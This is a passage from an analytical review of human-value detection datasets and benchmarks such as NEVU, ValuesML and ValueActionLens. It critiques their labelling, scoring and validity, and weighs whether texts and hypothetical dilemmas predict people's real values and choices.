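Five students audited a sample of 285 units, each with an actor and evidence from the article, and judged about 84% of the value labels correct. The share was highest for action chains, at 89%, and lowest for subevents and story episodes, at about 82% each. More of the labels come from subevents than from any other unit, so accuracy over the whole dataset is probably slightly below 84%. The sampling error is about four points either way.

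An audit of this sort can find wrong labels but not missing ones. Both affect how to interpret a program's score. Suppose a reader with perfect judgement took the NEVU test. If 16% of the reference labels are wrong, this reader would match only 84% of them. If the reference labels also leave out 30% of the values that are really there, 30% of the reader's answers would count as errors. The reader's F1 would be:

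$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.70 \times 0.84}{0.70 + 0.84} \approx 0.76$$

The 30% figure is hypothetical because the real share is unknown. But unless the real share is far higher, label errors explain only part of the low scores that follow.

### What the scores measure

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models by prompting alone. They then trained the four smallest on NEVU with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table gives micro F1 on the 54 values, as a percentage, for the four small models and four of the larger ones.

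| Model | Prompting only | After training on NEVU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1 | Not trained |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.4 | Not trained |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.0 | Not trained |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 43.9 | Not trained |
| Ministral-3-8B | 25.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.1 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 55.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.6 | 52.5 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better when prompted.

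Two of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, were on the first labelling panel. That panel had to be unanimous, so both had proposed every label it settled, which could have given them an unfair advantage. One possible sign of this is that Gemini beat Claude Opus 4.5 overall only because of its lead on whole articles (53.4 to 47.8), while Opus was ahead on the other three kinds of unit. But DeepSeek-Reasoner did no better than GPT-5.2, which had no part in the labelling, so being on the panel can't have helped very much in general.

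After training, the small model Llama-3.1-8B went from 13.0 to 55.3 and overtook all the large models. Wang and colleagues rightly conclude that NEVU provides a strong signal for learning. As with the small network trained on ValuePilot, though, some of what the small models learned may be patterns specific to the labelling pipeline, such as how many values it tends to assign and which of several similar values it usually chooses. The same pipeline labelled the test articles, so learning those patterns also raises a model's score.

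The four small models finished within three points of one another, although they had started 15 points apart. This could be because most of the gain came from conventions that any of them could pick up, or because label noise limited them all equally. NEVU doesn't include a test set that people labelled without seeing any model's proposals, which would help to distinguish learning about values from learning the pipeline's labelling patterns.

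In a separate comparison with equal numbers of units from each genre of article, models did best on reports of current events. On whole articles, they scored up to about seven points higher on these reports than on background analysis. The gap was smaller for subevents and the two middle-sized units, perhaps because these units leave out the explanation that surrounds the events in an analysis piece.

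### The neglectful father

One of NEVU's published cases describes a woman, Teresa, who grew up with an alcoholic mother. Both parents were emotionally unavailable, and Teresa became the family's peacemaker and a second mother. She blames her father for failing to intervene. The task is to label the father's values in this action chain.

| Source of the answer | Aligned | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
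| Reference label | None | Be responsible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Be responsible, have the own family secured, be loving, be helpful |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | Be helpful, be honest, be forgiving, be loving, be responsible, have loyalty towards friends | Be humble |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | None | Be responsible |

Wang and colleagues attribute the untrained Llama's answer to a "good parent" template: the model associates fathers with care and responsibility, and its answer doesn't reflect the evidence about this one. This is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. Llama may tend to give pleasant labels to everyone. In another published case, about Muslims arriving to pray at Hagia Sophia, it also marked "be helpful" and "be honest", which nothing in the passage supports. Or it may have labelled the wrong person, since "be helpful", "be loving" and "be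 responsible" describe Teresa well.

To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the passage the same and ask for Teresa's values, then replace "father" with "lodger" and ask again. If the answer stayed the same for Teresa, the model would be ignoring the actor. If it became negative for the lodger, that would support the template explanation.

Gemini's answer is more troubling for the benchmark, because the three extra values that Wang and colleagues treat as errors of "semantic inflation" are defensible. A father who was unapproachable and did nothing for his children was arguably failing to be loving or helpful, and Teresa complains that her home wasn't secure. Gemini's F1 for this case is only 0.40 because one of its four labels matches the reference, while the trained Llama gets 1.0 by leaving out the extra values. In the Hagia Sophia case, Gemini similarly loses points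 for adding "be respecting traditions" to the reference label of religious faith.

Naming the father makes clear whose conduct the label describes, but not what his motives were. All the evidence comes from his daughter, Teresa. He might have cared a great deal about responsibility and believed that keeping quiet would hold the family together. "Contradictory: be responsible" is a reasonable judgement of his behaviour as Teresa remembers it, but it doesn't establish his position on the value circle.

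### Whether naming the actor helps

Every model in Wang and colleagues' experiments received the actor's name, so the experiments don't show how much naming the actor helps. The father case still makes actor labels seem necessary, since the same passage would plausibly be labeled contradictory to responsibility for the father and aligned with it for Teresa.

It could be small, because a program can ignore the actor and still score fairly well. Suppose that, in the sentence about the minister and the banned march, the minister's reference label is "have a safe country" (aligned) and the marchers' is "have freedom of action" (contradictory). A program that gave both labels to both actors would get two right and two wrong and miss none, for an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than any model's overall score on NEVU. Many of NEVU's units are easier still, because subevents usually centre on a single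 actor, and naming that actor adds little to what the text already makes clear.

A proper test would run each model three times on units with at least two actors: with the right actor's name, with no name, and with another actor's name. If scores barely fell without the name, the model would have been labelling the text rather than the actor. The third run would show whether the labels change with the name.

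FEHU (Fact-based Event-centric Human-value Understanding), a shared task at NTCIR-19, may soon provide more results. NTCIR is a Japanese programme for evaluating information-access technology, and several of NEVU's creators organise the task. Teams receive news articles and a list of main actors, then predict each actor's values for the whole article and for each subevent. According to the NTCIR website, the organisers were due to return results to teams on 1 August 2026, before a conference in Tokyo on 8–10 December. No results were public as of 5 December.

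The official test labels for FEHU are hidden. According to NTCIR-19 FEHU's *NEVU Research Dataset (Supplementary Resource)*, the public NEVU release excludes them and overlaps only with some of the task's training and development data. Teams' scores should therefore be fairly comparable. But the task always supplies the actors' names, so we can't tell from the results how much the names contribute unless a team tests its system without them.

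*FEHU Track* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how actor labels could be useful. In the source text, the US Environmental Protection Agency exposes Volkswagen's use of software to manipulate emissions tests. Volkswagen is labelled as contradicting the values "be honest" and "be responsible". A language model might badly paraphrase the text to say that Volkswagen had "initiated software updates" to optimise emissions. Comparing Volkswagen's labels before and after the paraphrase would expose the distortion. A label for honesty without an actor would be less useful, because the agency arguably served honesty by exposing the fraud.

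### Whether linking events helps

Wang and colleagues did run a controlled experiment on the other half of their idea, that related events belong together. They compared each of 412 action chains and 353 story episodes with a random group that had the same actor and number of subevents but a different selection of subevents. Models had to predict the same reference labels in both conditions.

Every model did better with the true groups. F1 was 7.6 to 9.7 points higher for action chains and 4.7 to 6.5 points higher for story episodes. Almost all of the gain came from recall, which rose by 13 to 19 points. Precision hardly changed for action chains and fell by 3 to 7 points for story episodes. Wang and colleagues conclude that the groups are meaningful and provide useful context.

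However, the design makes this result hard to avoid. The reference labels describe the true group, and part of the labelling procedure derives them from that group's events. In the Paris example, the labels for the attack chain describe the attacker entering, stabbing people and killing some of them. A random group might replace the stabbing with a police search of the attacker's home. The text would then lack some of the evidence for the labels, so a model's recall should fall whether or not the original grouping was good.

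Each true group also had the advantage of a written description of the whole chain or episode, while the random groups had only the summaries of their subevents. Some of the gain might come from this extra text.

However, the random groups presumably lowered the scores less than completely unrelated events would have, because a random group could share most of its events with the true one, as long as the two weren't identical. If an actor takes part in six subevents and the true group has four, a random group would share about 2.6 of the four on average.

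To test whether surrounding events help, researchers would need to keep the target and its labels fixed. They could show a model one subevent alone, then with its linked events, and then with the same number of unlinked events. Context would have helped if the linked events improved the model's predictions of the original subevent's labels. The existing experiment instead shows that models do better with the text the labels describe than with a partial substitute.

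NEVU's reference labels offer some indirect evidence about context. In a sample of 192 articles, Wang and colleagues compared the labels on larger units with those on the subevents inside them. On average, 61% of an actor's values for an action chain also appeared on at least one of its subevents, while the other 39% appeared on none. This is consistent with some values becoming clear only when the events are seen together.

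But story episodes include more context than action chains, and a smaller share of their values were new, only 11%. If wider context revealed hidden values, that share should have been larger. Action chains also lacked about half of the values assigned to their own subevents. Wang and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to the labelling procedure, which seems right. The pipeline may have assigned different values to much the same events because they were presented in a different form.

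### Nearby sentences in ValuesML

ValuesML allows a more direct test of context because its labels belong to single sentences, so a program can be tested on each sentence with or without its neighbours. Touché used the dataset for its ValueEval'24 competition. The first task was to find the values in each sentence, and the second was to decide whether the sentence attained or constrained each one. The best official entry for English had a macro F1 of only about 0.28 on the 19 values.

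Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, tried to improve on this with models that run on a single consumer graphics card. They used the English version of the dataset, in which sentences from other languages are machine-translated. Their additions included nearby text, dictionaries of moral and psychological words, and the topic. None raised macro F1 by more than 0.005 on average, too little to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

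Changing the cut-off for assigning a value was much simpler and helped more. A program usually assigns a value when it estimates the probability at more than 0.5, but its estimates for a rare value such as humility seldom get that high, so it hardly ever predicts one. Choosing a better cut-off on separate validation data raised the basic model's score from 0.282 to 0.315, and combining several models brought it to 0.332. A companion study, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), reports gains of up to 0.05 from choosing a separate cut-off for each value.

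The companion study also tried using the structure of the value circle. The program first predicted broad groups, such as conservation, and could then assign only values from those groups. This often lowered the score, because missing a group ruled out every value in it.

Even deciding whether a sentence expresses any value was difficult, with a best F1 of about 0.73. About half the sentences in the dataset express a value, so a program that always answered yes would score about 0.67.

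Nearby text may have added so little because the experts who labelled ValuesML had to choose the most prominent value, which is usually visible in the sentence itself. Models could then reproduce the labels without context, even if they would need it to understand what the people in the article care about. Another possible explanation is that the models were too small to use the extra text. However, language models with seven to nine billion parameters did worse than the combined smaller models, so increasing size alone didn't solve the problem.

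That last result contrasts with NEVU, where training made models of about this size the best performers. The trained Llama also had a macro F1 of 0.44 on NEVU's 54 values with directions, compared with 0.33 for the best system on ValuesML's 19 values without them, even though more categories should make a task harder. Some of the difference could arise because language models chose most of NEVU's labels, which may be easier for other language models to reproduce than experts' labels. But NEVU also supplies an actor and selected evidence, and about half of the sentences in ValuesML have no value to find, so the scores can't show whether the source of the labels contributed to the difference.

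Both of Yeste and Rosso's studies merge "attained" and "constrained" into one label, so they don't test whether context helps distinguish the two, which is where it should help most. For example, "The court struck it down" is about freedom whether "it" is a ban on marches or a law protecting them, but a reader needs the previous sentence to know whether freedom was attained or constrained.

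## Whether labels on a text match its writer's own values

Of the five things a label could measure, the writer's own priorities are the easiest to check, because the writer can fill in a questionnaire. ValueNet, the argument datasets and ValuesML don't include questionnaire answers from writers, so the evidence comes from other collections, mostly of essays and social media posts, whose writers also took a value survey.

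### How the comparison works

Researchers collect texts from several hundred people and ask the same people to complete one of Schwartz's questionnaires. A program scores each person's texts for each value, for instance by counting related words. The researchers usually subtract each person's average from both sets of scores, as in the example of Anna and Ben. Then, for each value, they correlate the text scores with the survey scores across people. A correlation close to 1 for tradition means that the people who write most about tradition also rank it highest, while a correlation of 0 means that the texts don't help predict who ranks it high.

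### Essays and Facebook posts

Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015), in *Values in Words*, compared people's writing with their answers to a values survey, under conditions that strongly favored a match. They asked 767 online workers to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The workers also rated the 57 items of the Schwartz Value Survey. The researchers used a program to group words that tended to occur together in the essays on values, which produced 16 themes, such as faith, honesty and work. A person's score on a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

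Some results made sense. People who used many religious words tended to rank tradition high and self-direction low. But the correlations were much weaker than Boyd and colleagues would have expected from two measures of the same thing, and they were even weaker for 1,260 Facebook users who had taken the survey.

Boyd and colleagues mainly blame the questionnaire. Their value themes correlated at 0.1 or more with 14 of the 27 themes in the essays about the past week, while the survey scores did so with only 6. This comparison favours the value themes, because someone who likes writing about their children will probably do so in both essays. That habit would link the two essays even if neither reflected the writer's priorities.

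Boyd and colleagues also describe a respondent, "Participant Z", whose survey scores supposedly show no strong values. Z's essay scored 4.76% on the work theme, compared with an average of 1.10%. But the essay has only 84 words, so this score comes from just four words, probably "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in "hoping for the best". The survey was also more informative than Boyd and colleagues suggest. Z ranked power far below every other value, which fits an essay that never mentions status or influence.

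*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) uses Schwartz's ten values instead of themes found in the data. Experts assigned words to values, and the researchers kept the 1,068 words that tended to occur with others from the same value in real texts. They assumed that people refer more often, positively or negatively, to values they consider important, so "dangerous" and "safe" both count towards security. They tested the dictionary on Boyd and colleagues' essays and on posts by Facebook users who had taken the survey. The table gives the correlation between each value's text and survey scores.

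| Basic value | Essays | Facebook posts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Hedonism | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Achievement | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Power | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Conformity | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| Tradition | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Benevolence | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Universalism | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The correlations average about 0.16 for the essays and 0.07 for Facebook. Even the best Facebook result, 0.16 for tradition, is not much use for judging an individual. Suppose you picked two users at random and guessed that the one who wrote more about tradition also ranked it higher. If the scores follow a bell curve, you would be right about 55% of the time.

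The dictionary's scores match writers' own values best for tradition, probably because religion clearly affects which words people use. Its tradition scores correlate at 0.79 with a separate count of religious words, so they may be a poor measure for people who care about customs but not religion.

Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared each person's whole ranking of the ten values in the two measures. The average correlation was 0.41 for essays and 0.33 for Facebook posts. A program could do fairly well on this comparison by giving everyone the same typical ranking, because most people put benevolence above power. When the researchers removed this shared pattern, the averages fell to 0.20 for essays and 0.10 for posts. In an earlier study they cite, the corresponding correlation was 0.66 when people described the values of someone they knew well.

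Combining many categories of words can predict a writer's values better than a simple dictionary. Ponizovskiy and colleagues describe a study of 799 Reddit users in which no single category correlated above 0.18 with a survey value, but all the categories together accounted for 14% to 18% of the variation in survey scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4. However, fitting many categories at once can exaggerate the match unless researchers test the result on new people.

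### What a weak correlation can mean

Texts could match a survey poorly because they reflect something other than the writer's priorities. But random error in either measure also lowers the correlation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error, and the standard formula for the effect, known as attenuation, is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{text}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{survey}}}$$

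Suppose the true correlation between what people write about and what they prioritise is 0.6, the text scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the survey has a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would then be 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38. A researcher who ignored measurement error would conclude that the texts account for 14% of the variance in people's priorities, when the true figure is 36%.

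We can use the formula in reverse to estimate how much random error might have lowered the dictionary correlations. One way to estimate reliability is to score the same people twice. Ponizovskiy and colleagues did this for 1,235 bloggers, typically about eight months apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.32 on average. If the survey's reliability is 0.8, a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.51. Correcting for this raises the average correlation from 0.16 to about 0.31 for the essays and from 0.07 to about 0.14 for Facebook. So random error probably halves the measured correlations, but the corrected ones are still modest. Error can't explain the results for power and security, because a correlation of zero stays zero after any correction.

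These corrections depend heavily on which measure of reliability is used. The dictionary's internal consistency, meaning how consistently words for the same value appear together within texts, averages 0.94. Using that figure would raise the essay average only from 0.16 to 0.18. I think the repeated scores are the better guide, because internal consistency can be high even when a writer's scores change from one text to the next. Someone describing a wedding, for example, will use many words related to tradition, even if they never mention tradition again.

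The formula also assumes the errors in the two measures are unrelated. People who want to appear generous may exaggerate benevolence both online and in the survey, which would make the observed correlation too high.

### Why people write about values they rank low

Several of the dictionary's word categories correlate more strongly with other values than with the value they are named for. On Facebook, people who used many conformity words were somewhat more likely to rank self-direction high (a correlation of 0.17), but not especially likely to rank conformity high. Security words followed the same pattern (0.14). Benevolence words correlated more with tradition (0.17) and conformity (0.15) than with benevolence (0.07).

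Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that the audience matters. Talking about power is frowned upon, so the people who do it may be those who care least about others' opinions, while talking about kindness is a way of fitting in. As support, they say that removing the shared part of people's rankings made a much larger difference on Facebook, where the audience is bigger, than in the essays. But the drop was 0.23 on Facebook and 0.21 for the essays, which is hardly evidence for their explanation.

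Complaints could produce the same pattern. A person who resents rules may write about them constantly, and the dictionary counts those words towards conformity. Recording whether a text supports or opposes a value should help in that case, but when the researchers adjusted the essay scores for negation and similar cues, the average correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.14. The correlations for power, security and conformity rose by at most 0.06. The adjustment was crude and would miss complaints worded without such cues.

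Threats also lead people to write about values they may normally give little thought to. Someone whose house was burgled last week will write about locks and police whatever their usual priorities. Even a lasting interest in a topic needn't match the expected ranking of values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found more words for openness to change in Republican than in Democratic manifestos from 1960 to 2016, although Republican supporters tend to rank those values lower in surveys. They suggest that individual freedom is itself the tradition the party wants to preserve.

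Questionnaires can also be inaccurate, because respondents may flatter themselves or misjudge what they care about, and they can only rate the items on the list. Boyd and colleagues note that someone whose guiding value is to "be a good mother" can't report exactly that. Survey answers also don't record how people behave. But if questionnaires were mostly noise, people who know a respondent well wouldn't match the respondent's answers as closely as they do. Some of that agreement may come from having heard the respondent describe themselves, but it still makes me doubt that the survey is the main reason for the weak results.

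### Letting a language model read the texts

Language models should be better at reading values from text than word counts, which are crude. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Generative Psychometrics for Values and tries it on 791 blogs. GPT-3.5 first splits a blog into short statements about what the writer does, wants or thinks, such as handing found money to a police officer. ValueLlama, a small model trained partly on ValuePrism's machine-written labels, then classifies each statement as supporting or opposing a value. The writer's score is the average over all the statements, from −1 to +1.

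Labelling with a model avoids some of the dictionary's obvious mistakes. If a blogger writes that a classmate's goal is to become a pilot, the dictionary counts the word "goal" towards the blogger's self-direction, while the model can attribute the goal to the classmate.

However, Ye and colleagues compared the scores with the dictionary's scores for the four wider groups of values, not with the bloggers' own survey answers. The correlations for matching groups were 0.04 for self-transcendence, 0.07 for conservation, 0.04 for openness to change and 0.09 for self-enhancement. With 791 blogs, a correlation has to reach about 0.07 to differ significantly from zero, so only self-enhancement clearly does. Ye and colleagues accept that the correlations are "not strong" but count them as support. That support is very weak, especially since the dictionary's scores barely match surveys. The low correlations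 could equally mean that the model is much better than the dictionary, but only the bloggers' own answers could show whether it is.

Ye and colleagues also report that 86.6% of the judgements on single statements agreed with the writer's overall score, which they take as a sign of stable values. But the model could reach about the same consistency by assigning the same values to everyone. Men and women both had positive average scores on nine of the ten values, mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If each statement counted as a full +1 or −1, an average of 0.75 would mean that 87.5% of statements supported the value.

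The scores did show some expected gender differences, such as higher benevolence among women (0.75) than men (0.69). This is mild evidence that the method captures something about groups.

A case study in *EAVIT* takes the World Values Survey answers of 20 real people, has a language model play each person and give opinions on 20 topics, and then compares the values detected in those opinions with the original answers. Because the model wrote all of the text, the experiment, as with ValuePilot, tests only whether a program can recover values that someone gave to a model.

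*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) used people's own words. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging 159 messages each, and a model then predicted each person's answers to a 57-item Schwartz questionnaire. Yun and colleagues describe the match with the real answers as moderate. The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, perhaps because people rarely have reason to mention customs to a chatbot. Participants complained that the model made too much of whatever they had happened to talk about.

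This is the most relevant of the three studies, but it had only 20 participants. If the correlation for some value were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. A moderate match could also come partly from the typical ranking of values that most people share. By the end, 13 of the participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but this is evidence of persuasion more than accuracy, since people easily accept plausible descriptions of themselves.

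### Communities and individuals

Averaging over many writers should remove much of the random error, so text scores might work better for groups than for individuals. Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) tested this on Reddit in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*. They trained one program on ValueNet and Webis-ArgValues-22 to detect which values a post expresses, and another on ValueNet to detect whether the post supports or opposes those values. The first program matched the datasets' labels well, with a macro F1 of 0.76. They applied both programs to about nine million posts and comments in 11,616 communities.

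Across 32 countries, the scores of local Reddit communities correlated positively with Schwartz questionnaire results for tradition (0.22), stimulation (0.16) and security (0.10). The correlations were close to zero for hedonism (0.04), universalism (0.01) and conformity (−0.04), and negative for self-direction (−0.12), achievement (−0.16), power (−0.21) and benevolence (−0.31). The average was −0.03. With 32 countries, a correlation needs to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so none of these results means much alone. But if the scores were a good measure of national values, most of the correlations should have been clearly positive.

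Borenstein and colleagues suggest that Reddit users differ from survey respondents, and that people online mostly react to things. Averaging can't remove these errors, because they affect most of a country's posts in the same way. The programs also learned from short English scenarios and arguments, but then had to work on machine translations of many of the posts.

The results for US states were much better. Reddit communities for more conservative states scored higher on tradition (a correlation of 0.55), as did those for more religious states (0.63). However, these comparisons covered only one value, and they used surveys of ideology and religiosity rather than of values. Also, the tradition score measures how much people discuss tradition, whether or not they favour it, so Reddit's atheism community is among the highest scorers.

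Even a perfect match at the state level wouldn't show that the scores measure individuals' values. Suppose that 60% of people in one state and 30% in another rank tradition high, and that religion takes up 20% of the local news in the first state and 10% in the second. If everyone comments on the news regardless of their own values, scores based on their posts will rank the two states correctly. But within either state, a user's posts won't indicate whether that user ranks tradition higher than a neighbour does. Borenstein and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning values only to whole communities, which they also do to protect users' privacy.

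## Whether invented scenarios predict real choices

A questionnaire and a blog post both record what a person says, so comparing them doesn't show what the person does when a choice requires giving something up. Many value datasets contain situations that nobody has faced, such as the household dilemmas in ValuePilot and RobotValues, and an answer to such a dilemma may not show what a person or a model would really do.

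As with the scores for Reddit communities, stated and real choices can match for a group without matching for each member. If 80 of 100 people say they would return a lost wallet and 80 of the same 100 later return one, as many as 40 may have been wrong about what they would do.

### Money and pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave each of 20 volunteers £20 and asked them to make 20 decisions. Each time, the volunteer could pay up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person, and paying the full £1 cancelled it. The volunteers had met this person and felt a mild sample shock themselves. They then watched what they believed was live video of the shocks. At the end, they could multiply their remaining money by up to ten.

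Another 26 people, who only read a short description, said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% had predicted the opposite, that volunteers would keep less when the shocks were real.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked whether people would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The published average and standard deviation (£5.43) are what we would see if 24 of the 26 people gave up all their money and two kept it all. In the lab, someone could pay 40p each time and keep £12, but in the written version that person would have had to choose between giving up the full £20 and keeping it.

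A second study added detail in steps, using new volunteers and imaginary money. One group read a longer description, another worked through all 20 decisions on a computer, and a third also met the other person and felt the sample shock. People kept more money at each step, and the 15 people in the third group kept about as much as those with real money. FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that people with little context fall back on the rule against harming others. If so, the written scenario was misleading mainly because it lacked detail, and less because nothing was at stake. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a difference of about £3, and moving from reading to making 20 decisions also changed the form of the answer.

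Disbelief in the shocks doesn't seem to explain why people kept the money. The researchers excluded four doubters, and the 15 volunteers who were most convinced still kept £11.75 on average. Recruitment is a more serious concern. The volunteers with real money had signed up for a study of economic decisions, while the written version described a psychology experiment, which may have made the money less prominent. Since nobody did both versions, the study can't show whether a person's answer on paper predicts what they do when the money is real.

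### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested the same people twice. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, 192 students first answered hypothetical moral dilemmas online. A week or two later, they came to a lab and saw a shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The five mice would receive a shock unless the student pressed a button to divert it to the single mouse. The shock was fake, but the students didn't know that.

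The students' questionnaire answers did not predict whether they pressed the button. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour* reports that, among students who pressed it, those who had favoured the greater good in the questionnaire did so faster and reported less doubt and discomfort. A separate, smaller group that only imagined the mice was twice as likely to leave the single mouse alone as the group that faced the real choice.

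The claim that questionnaire answers predict imagined choices but not real ones is weaker than it seems. A preference for the greater good had an odds ratio of 2.14 for the choice about imagined mice and 1.35 for the choice about real ones (1 would mean no connection). If a student otherwise had a 50% chance of pressing the button, these ratios would raise it to 68% and 57%. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) object that the original analysis never compared the two ratios directly, since one result can be statistically significant and the other not even if the underlying effects are the same.

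In both experiments, people were more willing to cause harm in reality than in hypothetical scenarios, but this isn't a general rule. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford cite a dilemma about orphans losing meals. When the choice was real, 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants acted to spare the larger number, compared with 91% and 73% when it was hypothetical. People can be more or less willing to cause harm when the choice is real, so researchers can't correct hypothetical answers by a standard amount.

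Real conduct also needs interpretation, because it shows what people chose more reliably than why they chose it. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises the habit of classifying "do something" as utilitarian (aiming at the best overall outcome) and "do nothing" as deontological (following moral rules). A student who left the button alone might have been obeying a rule against harm, but could equally have frozen or distrusted the machine.

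### Realism and control

The mouse experiment is part of a long debate about sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one victim spares several. In the usual example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Critics complain that such cases are absurd and leave out most of what people consider in real life. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* tested whether realism matters by using dilemmas based on historical events. Participants found these more plausible, spent longer on them and took them more seriously. This is good evidence that realistic dilemmas engage people more, but it doesn't show that they predict conduct better, because participants only had to answer questions.

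Defenders of trolley dilemmas reply that they were never meant to predict real choices. *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best* (Plunkett and Greene, 2019) argues that their value lies in the contrast between cases. People reliably approve of diverting the trolley with a switch but disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. One person dies to save five in both cases, so the difference in approval must come from how that person dies. Extra realism would make the cause harder to isolate. *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) offers a related philosophical defence, arguing that fanciful examples are meant to shape specific beliefs in an audience, not to model everyday decisions.

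This is a good defence of using scenarios to learn what affects a judgement, but it's less helpful for a dataset that treats the answer to one scenario as a person's or a model's likely behaviour. Differences between versions of a scenario may also not carry over to other settings. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) examined how the decision-maker's role affects moral judgements in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*. The effect reversed when they moved the same problem from a trolley track to a more familiar setting.

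### Models choosing between written actions

Research on language models has borrowed the idea of a gap between values and actions, but the "action" is usually another written answer. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) describes ValueActionLens, which combines 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 of Schwartz's more specific values. For each combination, a model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The tested models first rated their agreement with a value in a setting such as health in Nigeria. In a separate task, they chose between the two actions.

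Shen and colleagues describe the gaps they found as alarming. Their main score is an F1 of 0.56 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 0.18 for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. But the two answers matched in 85% of the 7,392 cases for the first model and 81% for the second. Their F1 is low because it treats "disagree" as the positive answer, and the models agreed with most values. If "agree" were the positive answer, both models would score about 0.9. Cohen's kappa avoids this arbitrary choice, and the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Newer models have replaced both, but the scoring problem would affect a test of any model.

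One of the actions reads, in part, "I make decisions for my family about which health care provider to visit". A language model has no family, so choosing this sentence is not really an action. The design is useful for finding inconsistency between two ways of asking about a value, but it can't show that a model would act against its stated values when someone gives it work to do.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (*Knowing But Not Doing*, 2026) used more realistic situations and added a human comparison. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two models write an action for each of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models and 47 people then answered multiple-choice questions about what to do and completed a standard 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. The questionnaire profiles correlated with the scenario choices at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models.

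The scenario choices may depend more on the options than on who is choosing. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above, and the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the human average. In a question about personal finance, for example, the action written for security will often be better advice than the one written for hedonism. Someone who ranks hedonism high could choose the sensible option without hypocrisy, which would weaken the link between scenario choices and questionnaire answers. People were also inconsistent, giving the same answer to a repeated question only 69% of the time.

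Huang, Qin and colleagues also report that four models picked the action that best fitted a named value 89% of the time, but did so slightly less often, by at most 6.6 percentage points, when told to answer as a person who strongly holds that value. The researchers call this "role-play resistance". It needn't be a failure, because a person who cares strongly about achievement has other values too and won't choose the most ambitious option every time.

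### Items based on what people endorse

*Value Portrait* labels a text by the values of the people who identify with it, rather than by an annotator's judgement. The dataset contains 104 real queries from chatbot users, Reddit and an advice column, each with five replies written by GPT-4o. About 46 people rated each reply for how similar it was to their own thoughts, then completed a 21-item Schwartz questionnaire. If higher ratings for a reply correlate with ranking security high, the reply counts as an item for security, whatever values its wording invokes.

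A scenario written to display a value may not appeal to people who hold that value. One reply advises a lonely person to contact family, old friends or colleagues, and most annotators would probably label it benevolence. But people who identified with it tended to rank achievement high (a correlation of 0.49) and benevolence low (−0.34). Of 80 replies that GPT-4o wrote to express a particular value, only nine correlated clearly with that value in people.

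Some of the surprising labels are probably due to chance. The dataset's makers tested 520 replies against ten values, for a total of 5,200 correlations, and 549 passed the threshold (above 0.3 in either direction and statistically significant). With 46 raters per reply, about 220 would pass by chance even if no reply was related to any value. The makers point out that when a reply is linked to two values in the same direction, the values are usually neighbours on the value circle. This is weak evidence that the links are real, because people who rank one value high tend to rank its neighbours high too, so a reply that correlates with one value by chance would often correlate with its neighbours as well.

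Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*. They estimated the links between replies and values using four fifths of the participants, then tested those links on the rest. People in the test group rated replies higher when they matched their own questionnaire profiles, so at least some of the links hold for new people.

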